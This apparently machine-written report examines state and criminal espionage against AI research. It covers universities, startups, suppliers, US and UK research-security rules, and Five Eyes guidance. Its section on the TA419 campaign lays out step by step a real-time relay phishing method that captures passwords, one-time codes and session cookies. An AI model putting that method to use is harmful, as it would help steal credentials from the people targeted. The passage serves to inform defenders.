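A university may employ more security staff than a startup has employees, but those staff rarely work closely with any one AI group. Departments often run their own networks, and a group may buy its own server with grant money and let a doctoral student look after it. The central IT office may not know what is on that server or who has an account.

People also come and go quickly. In a hypothetical group of 12, eight students and researchers stay four years on average, and four visitors or interns stay six months. About ten new people arrive each year (two plus eight), so after five years 62 people have had an account. If nobody closes old accounts, 50 of them belong to people who have left. Each account may still give access to the group's files, and a former visitor is unlikely to notice that someone else is using theirs.

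Academics also share early work because it helps them. They send drafts to friends for comments, describe half-finished experiments at workshops and lend code to people they have met once. A stranger who asks a company's engineer which experiments failed should raise suspicion, but in a university lab the same question from a visiting researcher is normal, and a student who refused to answer might seem rude.

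If a university has a research-security office, it usually covers every department and spends much of its time on grant forms, export rules and travel. If three people cover 3,000 researchers, they have less than two hours a year for each researcher. They are unlikely to know which AI group has an unusually valuable result, or which student has just accepted a job at a frontier lab.

Students may not know whom to tell when a suspicious stranger contacts them. Elsa Johnson, editor-in-chief of the student newspaper the Stanford Review, told Congress in March 2026 that "there was no university resource to call" when this happened to her, according to Citizen Portal. She wanted universities to set up anonymous reporting. Stanford has far more money than the 20-person firm described earlier, but its student was in much the same position as that firm's engineer.

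### What the American and British rules ask

The US has mostly protected openness since 1985, when President Reagan signed a directive called NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary work, which companies keep to themselves. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify the work if national security requires control.

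NSDD-189 limits what the government may restrict, but does little to protect work that a group plans to publish later. For example, a draft describing a better way to train models is unclassified but not yet public. The group is free to publish it, and NSDD-189 does not require them to store it securely until then.

A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, added duties for researchers and universities without abolishing that freedom. It followed work by an interagency group that Congress had ordered to protect federally funded research from theft and interference, according to AAU, an association of research universities. NSPM-33 has two main parts:

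1. Researchers who apply for federal grants must disclose their other posts, their other funding and any part in a foreign talent recruitment programme.
2. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a research-security programme, covering cyber security, foreign travel, training and export controls.

Disclosure works best on ties that leave a written record. If a professor reports a paid post at a Chinese university, the funder can accept it, ask for changes or refuse the grant. If the professor hides the post but lists it on a paper published in China, an official can find it by comparing the paper with the disclosure. That comparison would not reveal a stolen password, or a student who describes the group's work to a handler over the phone.

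The second part has been slow. Five and a half years after the memorandum, Keiser (2026), the head of research security at the National Science Foundation (NSF), told Congress that 14 departments and agencies were still developing a single way for universities to certify their programmes. Keiser also reported that NSF had added protections in 2026 to a scheme that gives researchers time on powerful computers. These protections are more directly relevant to AI than most disclosure rules.

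Britain relies more on advice. NPSA, which now runs the Trusted Research guidance, asks academics to find out who a partner is, who else might use the work and which parts need protection. Academics who ignore the guidance do not automatically lose a grant, whereas NSF can suspend or end one. NSF has terminated 20 awards and suspended 72 after referrals from its inspector general, and barred some researchers from all federal funding. But since 2023 it has been an offence in Britain for anyone to help a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct would do so, as Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) explains.

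### Which evidence concerns AI?

In the clearest AI case, academics accepted grants and there was no break-in. On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued a public alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it said has very strong ties to China's Ministry of State Security. MI5 says the institute's main purpose is to fund research that improves the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to institute-funded projects on AI, cyber security, covert communication and ways to hide messages, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

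MI5 thinks many of the academics acted in good faith. It has not published its evidence or said how many projects involved AI, so outsiders largely have to trust its claim of a link to the ministry. But the alert specifies who paid for the research and what it was for, which few other claims about universities do.

Paying for research also has an advantage over stealing it, because a funder can choose the question, while a thief gets only what the group was already working on. An intelligence service that needs a better way to hide messages can commission one, and the academics will explain their results and answer questions afterwards. This can work even if the group has strong security, as long as the academics don't know, or don't ask, where the money comes from.

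Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and Wonkhe points out that a foreign partner's ultimate source of funding is very difficult to trace. If a British group works with a Chinese university that receives money from the institute, the institute may never appear in the British university's accounts. The alert partly solves this problem by giving academics a name to ask about, and those who keep working with the institute can no longer easily claim that they had no way of knowing.

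The best-documented allegation of hacking has nothing to do with AI. In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, to the US to face nine counts over intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes the attack on one Texas university:

1. On about 19 February 2020, Xu told an officer of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau that he had broken into the university's network.
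2. About three days later, the officer told him to go after the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists who were studying COVID-19.
3. Xu later confirmed that he had the contents of the mailboxes.

These are allegations, and Xu has not been convicted. If they are true, the officer wanted material that scientists discuss by email but don't make public, such as unpublished results, failed experiments and grant plans. The same method would work against an AI group.

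The case is weaker evidence that spies choose universities because they are easy targets. Xu allegedly broke into a second Texas university through flaws in Microsoft's email software, during a campaign that compromised more than 12,700 US organisations. The Justice Department says China's contract hackers cast a wide net and then look for something to sell, an approach it calls "largely indiscriminate". By contrast, the officer's request for named virologists was deliberate, and a hospital or drug company with the same research might have been targeted too.

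The Stanford Review's *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* (2025) describes how someone calling himself Charles Chen posed as a Stanford student and contacted real ones through social media. He offered to pay for one student's trip to Beijing, advised her to keep it short to avoid visa scrutiny and asked her to talk only on the Chinese version of WeChat. She went to the authorities, who found that Chen had no link to Stanford and had used similar identities for years. Experts who helped her thought he probably worked for the Ministry of State Security.

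Nearly all of Chen's targets were women who studied China, so this part of the investigation is not about AI. Later accounts have made this less clear. West (2026), in *US Universities Under Foreign Espionage Siege*, describes the targets as students in technical fields and says Chen wanted research on semiconductors and AI. The Stanford Review's own account of Chen doesn't mention semiconductors or AI.

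Unnamed Stanford faculty also told the newspaper that people who are not professional spies pass sensitive know-how to China, particularly in AI and robotics. An unnamed expert said that a small number of the university's roughly 1,129 Chinese students report to the Chinese Communist Party. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people and looked for corroboration, and fear of retaliation is a good reason to stay anonymous. But the article does not identify an AI result that anyone took, so its statement that the interviews "confirm" a widespread campaign is too strong.

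The article's one named legal case is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 2020 prosecutors accused Chen Song, a visiting researcher at Stanford, of hiding links to the Chinese military to get a visa. The article cites the indictment as an example of how China directs its researchers, but omits that the Justice Department dropped the case in July 2021. Song was a neurologist, so the case didn't concern AI either.

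### What Congress heard

The House Education and Workforce Committee held a hearing on university espionage on 26 March 2026, with Johnson among the witnesses. *Opening Statement of Chairman Tim Walberg* (Walberg, 2026) relies mainly on Stanford and on criminal cases at the University of Michigan. According to West, three Chinese scholars at Michigan were charged with conspiring to smuggle biological materials into the US, and some of the charges were later dropped. Bringing materials into the country is not theft of American research, even if it is a crime, and this case had no connection to AI. According to NAICU's *House Hearing Focuses on Espionage*, Democrats thought the testimony showed that universities took the threat seriously and had safeguards.

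AI came up more directly in June, when Moolenaar's committee heard from David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Legis1, Shedd said that China had used America's open universities to collaborate with and recruit scientists, engineers and programmers who later gave it critical advantages in AI and other fields. Given his career, Shedd may well know of cases he cannot discuss, but the published remarks include none. They also group open collaboration and hiring with spying, although a Chinese university that hires an American-trained AI researcher for a better salary gains a lot of know-how without stealing anything.

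At the July hearing on the government's defences, Keiser described TRUST, a review process in which NSF checks grant proposals for foreign appointments, missing disclosures and possible security risks from the research itself. NSF started with quantum science in the 2025 financial year and moved to programmes in its technology directorate in 2026. Other critical fields will follow from late in the 2027 financial year, "as resources permit". An AI group with an ordinary NSF grant may therefore not have had a TRUST review.

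MI5 has also warned British universities about Chinese agents who contact staff and students through LinkedIn and offer them money. GB News' *MI5 issues major warning to British universities over threat from China* reports that the warning came in a 2026 briefing, the largest MI5 has given to the sector. The reported warning covers academics in general and includes no figures for AI.

There is good public evidence that China is interested in university AI research, but little that anyone has stolen secrets from a university AI group. Thefts may be going unnoticed, since few groups have anyone looking for them. Or China may get most of what it wants by reading papers, funding projects and hiring people.

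### The cost of suspecting scientists by origin

The US has already tried a large campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and it went badly for universities. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 and ended it in February 2022. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the main law against economic espionage and trade secret theft, and about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. (Some defendants were abroad, where US courts couldn't reach them, so the conviction rate overstates how weak the cases were.)

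Many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties and did not allege that the scientist had given away a secret. In the best-known case, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 with hiding links to China. They dropped the case a year later because they did not think they could prove it. When the Justice Department closed the China Initiative, its national security chief said he had seen no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

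Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, tried to measure the effect on scientists. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities, between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 42% were afraid to conduct research.
- 61% had thought about leaving the US.
- 45% of those who had received federal grants now avoided applying for them.

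Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower. Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving, though the same paper tracked affiliations on published papers and found a steady rise in moves back to China. If even a small share of these scientists left because of the investigations, the China Initiative would have sent China the skills it was supposed to protect. Copying one unpublished method gives a thief an advantage for a few months, while a senior researcher who moves takes decades of experience and will train students in the new country.

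### Do checks follow conduct?

People who want both security and fairness usually reply that officials should judge researchers of any origin by what they do and which ties they hide. At the June hearing, John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to require evidence before an investigation. A 2022 US law already goes some way towards this by barring research agencies from targeting people by race, ethnicity or national origin.

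There is also a practical argument against banning Chinese students. If 1% (an invented figure) of Stanford's 1,129 Chinese students passed on sensitive research, a ban would remove about 11 people who did so and about 1,118 innocent ones. A foreign intelligence service could still recruit someone of another nationality.

Actual rules and proposals vary in how well they meet the standard.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers action | Does it follow conduct? |
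|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under NSPM-33 | Hiding a post, funding or a talent programme | Yes, and everyone fills in the forms |
| Ban on "malign" talent programmes | Joining a programme linked to a country of concern that rewards acts such as unauthorised transfer of technology | Mostly, though it depends on the programme's country |
| NSF's planned ban on work with restricted entities | Collaborating with a listed institution, or taking its money or a post there | Mostly, though an open tie can also break the rule |
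| NSF's TRUST reviews | Foreign posts, missing disclosures or security risks in the research | In principle, but NSF had not written down its risk factors by January 2026 |
| Proposed ban on Chinese nationals entering national laboratories | Nationality | No |

The most recent dispute was over a proposed amendment to a defence bill. When a member of Congress asked about it in July, an official from the National Institutes of Health said the amendment would limit how many people could take part in research, according to Select Committee Democrats (2026).

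A fair rule can still produce unfair investigations. *Research Security* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the five agencies that fund most outside research. All had some safeguards against discrimination, such as several levels of review, but none had assessed whether they worked. GAO asked all five to do so. The Department of Energy disagreed, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination, and the Department of Defense did not comment. GAO's *Equal Opportunity*, a tracking page with updates as late as August 2026, lists all seven of the report's recommendations as open.

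Only NIH had data that GAO could test. NIH received 657 allegations of improper foreign influence between 2017 and 2024, of which 570 involved China. Asian scientists made up most of the cases, and racial differences in who was investigated remained after GAO adjusted for citizenship and year. But GAO found no significant racial difference in how often open cases ended in a serious violation.

GAO reasonably concludes that these results do not indicate discrimination in outcomes, but they cannot show whether NIH chose its cases fairly. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 scientists, and 5% of each group hide foreign income. An agency investigates 200 people chosen at random from the first group and 40 from the second, and finds ten offenders in the first and two in the second. The rate per investigation is 5% in both groups, so the outcomes look fair, but an offender in the first group was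 five times as likely to be caught.

At least part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China's recruitment programmes target scientists of Chinese origin, so even a fair search for undisclosed ties to those programmes would probably flag more of these scientists than others. To tell how much of the gap is due to bias, an agency would need to know how many scientists in each group had ties that deserved a check, and nobody has that figure. The other four agencies either don't collect data on race or can't link it to their reviews, and they don't plan to change that.

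Scientists who are wrongly accused may also have trouble defending themselves. GAO reports that the university, as the grant holder, usually responds to the agency. People GAO interviewed thought a university might put its relationship with the funder ahead of its researcher. A check on conduct is fair only if the accused can explain what they did, so here too practice falls short of the principle.

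### Fewer people to do the checking

Checks on conduct take more work than a ban based on passports. Someone has to read the disclosures, compare them with published papers and decide whether a missing affiliation is a lie or a mistake. Keiser told Congress that NSF's research-security office had ten staff at the end of 2024 and five in July 2026. In December 2025, Keiser gave the 2024 figure as eight, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Research Security Office Working to Rebuild After Staff Losses*, so the office lost three to five people. Five is enough to meet the legal minimum, but Keiser said the office would love to have more.

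Legis1 reports that the administration has also proposed a 26% cut to the office and NSF's inspector general, and a 15% cap on the overheads that universities can charge to grants. Universities pay for some of their security from those overheads. At the December hearing, Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat on the House science committee, supported research security but argued that cuts to science itself were doing damage that no security policy could prevent, according to AIP.

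NSF has typically received around 40,000 proposals a year. Spending an hour checking each one would take about 22 full-time staff. Software can do some of this work, and NSF is funding a tool called ARGUS to help with background research on partners. But when a program flags a Chinese affiliation, a person still has to find out whether the scientist disclosed it, and an understaffed office may be tempted to rely on the flag alone.

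## Do adversaries in fact choose the weaker links?

The argument that spies will go after startups, universities and suppliers instead of frontier labs rests on four premises:

1. Smaller organisations hold something worth taking.
2. An attacker can take it more easily there than from a frontier lab.
3. Attackers know this.
4. Attackers choose these organisations for that reason.

Most public evidence covers what smaller organisations hold and how easily someone can take it. Much less covers what attackers know, and very little covers why they choose one victim over another. Displacement depends on that choice, because spies will respond to new security measures at OpenAI or Anthropic by targeting suppliers only if they look for the easiest place to steal a secret.

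### How well each premise holds up

Smaller organisations clearly have material worth stealing. Data contractors have labs' grading rules, and the intruders at Fireworks reached customers' unfinished models. It is less clear how much this material would help a competitor, because none of the victims has shown that anyone used it to improve a model.

Suppliers' material was often easy to take. Anyone with the link could open Scale AI's manuals for Google, and the intruders at Mercor and Fireworks apparently needed only stolen credentials. Even the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model involved a third party. The evidence that suppliers are easier targets than frontier labs is weaker, because measuring the difference would require counting failed attacks on both, and victims rarely publish those.

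Attackers could also easily find out who holds what. Mercor's main customers are public knowledge, and many engineers name their employer on LinkedIn. An attacker able to run a network of fake consulting firms to approach AI researchers could find this information too. But this only shows what attackers could know. No public case includes an order or target list in which an intelligence service discusses a lab's suppliers.

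The hardest premise to test is that adversaries choose targets because they are weaker. Good evidence would be an order to attack a contractor because the lab was too difficult, or traces of one group failing at a lab and then breaking into its supplier. Neither has turned up in any of these cases.

A long list of small victims would not show that attackers choose weaker targets. Suppose an attacker scans 10 large AI companies and 990 small ones for the same software flaw, and finds it at 5% of the large companies and 20% of the small ones. On average, the attacker gets into 198 small companies and 0.5 large ones, so more than 99% of the victims are small even though the attacker did not single them out.

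### Who chose whom?

The table applies this distinction to six of the cases described earlier.

| Victim | Attacker, and who makes the link | What the attacker wanted | Did the attacker choose this victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 2026 | Criminals: TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM, and Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's files | Apparently money | Probably not; the attack hit users of LiteLLM in general |
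| Fireworks, 2026 | A known criminal group, according to Fireworks | Probably access to AI models, to resell | Possibly, as one of many companies that run models |
| Defence contractor in California, 2024 | North Korean IT workers, according to the US Justice Department | Wages, and perhaps data | Probably not; such workers apply to thousands of employers |
| University in Texas, 2020 | Xu Zewei, allegedly for China's Ministry of State Security; not convicted | COVID-19 research | The officer chose the scientists, but only after Xu was inside the network |
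| British academics, alert in 2026 | A Chinese research institute that MI5 ties to the same ministry; China denies it | Research on AI, cyber security and covert communication | Yes, apparently for their expertise |
| Stanford students | "Charles Chen", who probably worked for the ministry, according to experts who helped one student | Contact with people who studied China | Yes, apparently for their subject |

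Weak security mattered most in the criminal cases, where the attackers were opportunistic. In the state-linked cases where the attackers clearly chose their victim, they seem to have chosen it for what it knew. No case in the table involves a state-linked attacker choosing a victim for its weak security.

The criminal cases are weak evidence of how states behave, because criminals and states value different things. A thief who resells access to AI models can use a working key from almost any company. Suppose each key is worth 10 to the thief, whose chance of success is 5% at a lab and 40% at a contractor. Before costs, the expected value of an attack is 0.5 at the lab and 4 at the contractor, so the thief attacks the contractor. Now suppose a state wants a particular secret that is worth 100 to it, and the lab has the whole secret while the contractor has only a fragment worth 10. At the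 same odds, the expected value is 5 at the lab and 4 at the contractor, so the state attacks the lab.

State and criminal hacking are not always clearly separate. The Justice Department describes Chinese contract hackers who break into many organizations and then look for a buyer, and a state could also buy files from an ordinary criminal gang. Either way, a supplier's secrets could reach a foreign government that never chose to attack that supplier.

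### Fake invitations to AI policy experts

The evidence closest to the claim is *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), from the email security vendor Proofpoint. It describes how a hacking group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers "China-aligned" impersonated well-known people to steal the logins of US experts on AI policy.

Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reports that in February 2026 the operation used the name of a senior Anthropic employee to message an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. The message asked for feedback on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This was a controversial subject at the time, so the request would have seemed normal.

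A second campaign began on 8 July and worked like this:

1. The expert received an email in the name of Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House's science office, or later of the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited the expert to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist, or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. It did not ask for a password.
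2. If the expert replied, TA419 sent a shortened link that supposedly led to more information.
3. The link passed through several websites and ended at a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.
4. The fake page forwarded everything the expert typed to Microsoft in real time. Microsoft accepted the password and the one-time code, and TA419 kept the session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in.

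TA419 built the page from a free phishing kit and added its own module to follow each victim through the login, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). The page also ticked "Keep me signed in" automatically so the stolen session would last longer. One-time codes don't protect against this method. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which a browser uses only on the genuine site.

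TA419 chose these people deliberately. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted fewer than 10 individuals at a handful of organisations. They worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy at think tanks, universities and law firms, which mostly have much less security than a frontier lab.

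However, the group was probably not looking for a way into a lab. Proofpoint thinks the targeting suggests "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". For that purpose, the experts themselves were a good source, and the group used Anthropic's name only as bait. If they were a softer target, the harder one was probably the US government, whose plans some of them may hear about early. Nothing published shows that TA419 turned to think tanks after failed attempts on government officials.

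TA419 had been trying to steal passwords from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan since at least April 2025. Proofpoint regards the group's interest in AI as an extension of its work on defence, energy and foreign policy. The group's move to AI policy was therefore not a response to improved security at the labs either.

The link to China is plausible but indirect. Proofpoint bases it on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which fits what Chinese intelligence would want to know. Because Proofpoint considers the group Chinese partly based on whom it attacks, those attacks are not independent evidence of whom China attacks. Proofpoint does not tie the group directly to the Chinese government, and China has long denied carrying out cyber espionage.

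It is also unclear whether the campaign worked. Proofpoint did not name the targets or say whether TA419 got into any accounts. Reuters found one of the targets, Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the invitation from "Parker" was slightly off, asked other people in the field and realised it was fake. The real Parker knew of two people who had received such messages.

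### A lab's staff or its contacts?

An earlier campaign may fit the claim better. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes emails in May 2024 that carried SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. The emails posed as messages about an AI tool and targeted people at US organisations involved in AI, including some in academia, private industry and government.

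Again there were fewer than 10 of them. When Proofpoint looked them up in public sources, all appeared to have a direct connection to a single leading US AI organisation.

Whether this case supports the claim depends on what "connection" means, which Proofpoint's description leaves unclear. If the targets were academics and officials who worked with the organisation from outside, the attackers went after a leading lab through the people around it, as the claim predicts. If they were the organisation's own staff, this was a direct attack on the lab. The mention of academia and government suggests that at least some were outsiders, though a person can have both a university post and a job at a lab.

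Nobody has firmly tied this campaign to a state either, and Proofpoint could not link it with high confidence to a specific state objective. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use, and researchers at Cisco had suggested that its operators worked in Chinese. The attackers may speak Chinese, but that doesn't establish who employs them.

The 2024 emails and the 2026 invitations together had fewer than 20 known targets. These cases show that attackers single out people who work on AI at smaller organisations, but there are far too few of them to show that attackers prefer those people to a lab's own staff, even if both campaigns were state operations.

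### Attackers who went straight to large companies

People have also taken secrets from very large companies, or tried to. Of these cases, the courts have examined Linwei Ding's theft from Google most fully.

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service between May 2022 and May 2023. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of those chips to train large models. A Chinese technology company had offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his computer.

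In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out all the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

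The case shows that one of the world's richest technology companies can fail to stop an employee who copies files for a year. It provides less evidence about how attackers choose targets. Ding already worked at Google, so he had no reason to compare it with a data contractor. Prosecutors did not prove a link to the Chinese state, so the case can't show which targets that state prefers. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the January verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, describes the theft as benefiting China, so readers could easily count it as state espionage.

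The listening device at OpenAI would be better evidence against the claim if the allegations are true. Prosecutors accuse a former engineer on a product team of hiding it in a conference room that executives used. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court ordered the engineer to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that the accused had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". Someone who wants to hear OpenAI's executives discuss their plans has to get close to them, because data contractors and cloud companies don't have access to those conversations. Suppliers may therefore not offer a softer target for secrets like these.

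The Nvidia affair involved the head of a company. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his position as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. US officials reportedly believe that the Ministry of State Security had recruited her, an executive at a company called Megaspeed, and that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security, and Ma mentions no criminal charges. If the officials are right, China put considerable effort into one of the most closely watched people in the industry. Huang also had access to President Trump and senior officials, though, so the ministry may have wanted to know about more than chips.

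Anthropic's warning about job applicants with false identities is weaker evidence. In the sentence Constantin quotes from its filing, Anthropic does not tie these applicants to a government or suggest that it hired any of them. North Korean workers apply to companies of every kind, so Anthropic may have been one of the thousands of employers they tried rather than a company they singled out.

The largest operation is the alleged distillation of American models through the labs' public services. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Otto notes that several AI companies have made the same accusation. No court has made such a finding, and the companies compete with Chinese developers.

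If the accounts of distillation are accurate, they are strong evidence that adversaries do not generally prefer to target suppliers. In distillation, a copier trains its own model on a frontier model's outputs. The copier gets some of the frontier model's ability, though not its weights, at low risk and without attacking a supplier. A lab that notices will close the copier's accounts, but the copier can open more.

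These cases are compatible with a looser claim, that spies take the easiest route to a particular secret, whether through a contractor, a chief executive's private life or a service that a lab sells to the public. The looser claim is probably true but very hard to disprove, because almost any successful theft looks easy afterwards. To help someone decide which organisations to protect, the claim has to predict that an attacker will choose the supplier over the lab, and that version already has several apparent exceptions.

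### Which thefts become public

All of these cases are public because somebody noticed a theft or an attempt and disclosed it. Large companies are much better at noticing. Google, for example, detected what Ding was doing, reported it and gave evidence at the trial.

Google's systems caught a second alleged theft. Prosecutors have charged three Silicon Valley engineers over trade secrets about the processors in Google's phones, according to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*. Google noticed one engineer's activity and cut off her access in August 2023. If an engineer at a 20-person startup had copied the same number of files, it would probably have gone undetected, because the startup would not have been monitoring for it.

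Large companies also have more reasons to disclose what they find. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors when it went public, whereas a private startup can usually keep quiet. Reporters are more interested in a listening device at OpenAI than in one at a little-known company. Both differences make frontier labs look like more popular targets than they are.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. A breach at a supplier can become public several times because each affected customer may announce it, as Uber, Cursor and Notion did after the incidents they traced to Fireworks. Criminals also account for a larger share of the known thefts from suppliers than of all such thefts, because they advertise what they steal to get a ransom or find a buyer, while spies want the victim never to find out.

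The invented numbers below show how badly this can distort the picture.

| Thefts in one year | Actual number | Share that become public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| By states, from frontier labs | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| By states, from smaller organisations | 40 | 3% | About 1 |
| By criminals, from smaller organisations | 40 | 80% | 32 |

In this example, states steal from smaller organisations four times as often as from labs, but a reader of the news would see about three state thefts from labs for every one from a smaller organisation. The reader would also think criminals were behind nearly all the thefts from smaller organisations, when states were behind half of them.

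The public cases would look the same if states stole from smaller organisations only four times a year and 30% of those thefts became public, since that would again produce about one public case. States would then be stealing from labs more than twice as often as from smaller organisations. Nobody can tell these two situations apart without knowing how many thefts go unnoticed.

Delays in reporting make the problem worse. TA419 had been active for about a year and a half before Proofpoint published the first public report on it. If another group began attacking data contractors this autumn, the first public report might not appear until 2028. Security companies also mostly see attacks on their own customers, so their reports are less likely to include attacks on organisations that can't afford their products.

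### Why counting third-party breaches doesn't help

Breach statistics do not get around these biases. People who worry about suppliers often cite the share of breaches that involve a third party, from the annual data breach report by Verizon, a US telecoms company. Even a very high share would not show that attackers prefer suppliers.

One reason is that most companies have many suppliers. Suppose a lab has six, and each of the seven organisations has a 5% chance of a breach. On average there are 0.35 breaches, of which 0.30 are at suppliers, so about 86% of breaches happen at a supplier even though the suppliers are as secure as the lab and the attacker has no preference. If each supplier's chance is 15%, as in the earlier example, the share rises to 95%. The share can also grow from year to year just because companies buy more services from outside.

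General breach statistics include banks, shops and hospitals, and most of the attackers they record want money. They can show that attackers often get into companies through suppliers, which supports the premise that secrets are easier to take from suppliers, but they aren't evidence of how an intelligence service goes after a lab's training methods.

The labs' recent hiring of investigators offers, in principle, a better test. If displacement is real, state-linked approaches to suppliers should increase over the next year or two relative to approaches to the labs. But the new investigators will also notice approaches that the labs used to miss, so the number reported at labs may rise even if spies are moving elsewhere. A fair comparison would need an observer who can watch both groups with the same tools before and after the hiring, such as the FBI or a security company with customers in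 both groups.

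## What does the Five Eyes Secure Innovation guidance ask, and does it help?

The governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already advise small technology companies on how to protect themselves from spies, although nobody has shown that spies prefer small companies. Their campaign, Secure Innovation, is free and voluntary, and is mainly for founders who have no security staff.

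Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, launched the campaign in May 2021 with the body that later became NPSA, after consulting young technology companies. In October 2023 the heads of the five countries' domestic security agencies met in Palo Alto, California, and announced five shared principles. NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* describes these as based on the British campaign. On 28 October 2024 the other four countries released their own versions of the full guidance, according to NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*.

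The US government has since archived the web page that carried its version, but it has not withdrawn the advice. The *Resources* page on the current website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence still lists the documents with their October 2024 dates.

### The five principles

1. Know the threats. The founder works out who might want the company's technology and how they could get it. The American and New Zealand versions list seven routes: insiders, hacking, physical access, travel, investment, foreign laws and suppliers.
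2. Secure your environment. The company puts one board member in charge of security, lists the assets it could not survive losing, and limits access to people who need it. It also turns on basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login.
3. Secure your products. Engineers build security in from the start, and the company decides which ideas to protect and how.
4. Secure your partnerships. Before a deal with an investor, supplier or collaborator, the company asks why it wants the deal, who the other side is and what it will have to share. It then puts protections in the contract.
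5. Secure your growth. As the company expands, it screens recruits, trains staff, makes reporting routine and plans for incidents. It also prepares for foreign travel, export controls and foreign laws.

Checking who is on the other side of a deal takes the most work. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests asking whether a partner has links to a foreign military or security service, where its money comes from, and whether a law could force it to share data with its government. It also tells companies to consider how they would get their data back if the partner broke the deal. New Zealand's guide describes a local technology company that checked a potential customer, found undisclosed links to a foreign state and turned the customer down. The agencies that issued the guide think this prevented a probable attempt to get the company's technology, but they name neither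 the company nor the state, so outsiders can't check the account.

Employee reporting has a better-documented success. The British booklet for companies describes how criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee in 2020 to install malicious software at one of the company's factories. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested a Russian national. Tesla is a huge company, but a firm of any size could afford the measure that worked there.

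### What a 20-person AI startup might do first

The order of the principles is a poor guide to what a startup should do first. Screening, reporting and incident plans all come under the principle on growth, because a bigger team can no longer rely mainly on personal relationships for trust. A founder following that order could easily leave them until the company had 50 people. That would be a mistake for an AI startup whose founder has just left a frontier lab, because what the founder remembers from the lab is most valuable in the first few months.

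Suppose a 20-person startup has trained a model that predicts faults in power stations. It has the model's weights, the training code, notes on failed experiments, and logins to the systems of three energy companies. The table gives a rough order of priority, with invented estimates of staff time.

| Order | Step | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put one founder in charge of security and list the critical assets | 1 day |
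| 2 | Ask everyone to report odd offers to that founder, who keeps a log | 2 days, mostly a short briefing for all 20 people |
| 3 | Require a second proof of identity at login, cancel old keys, and cut access to the weights from 20 people to four | 5 days |
| 4 | Write a one-page incident plan and rehearse it | 2 days |
| 5 | Decide what investors and customers may see at each stage of a deal | 1 day |
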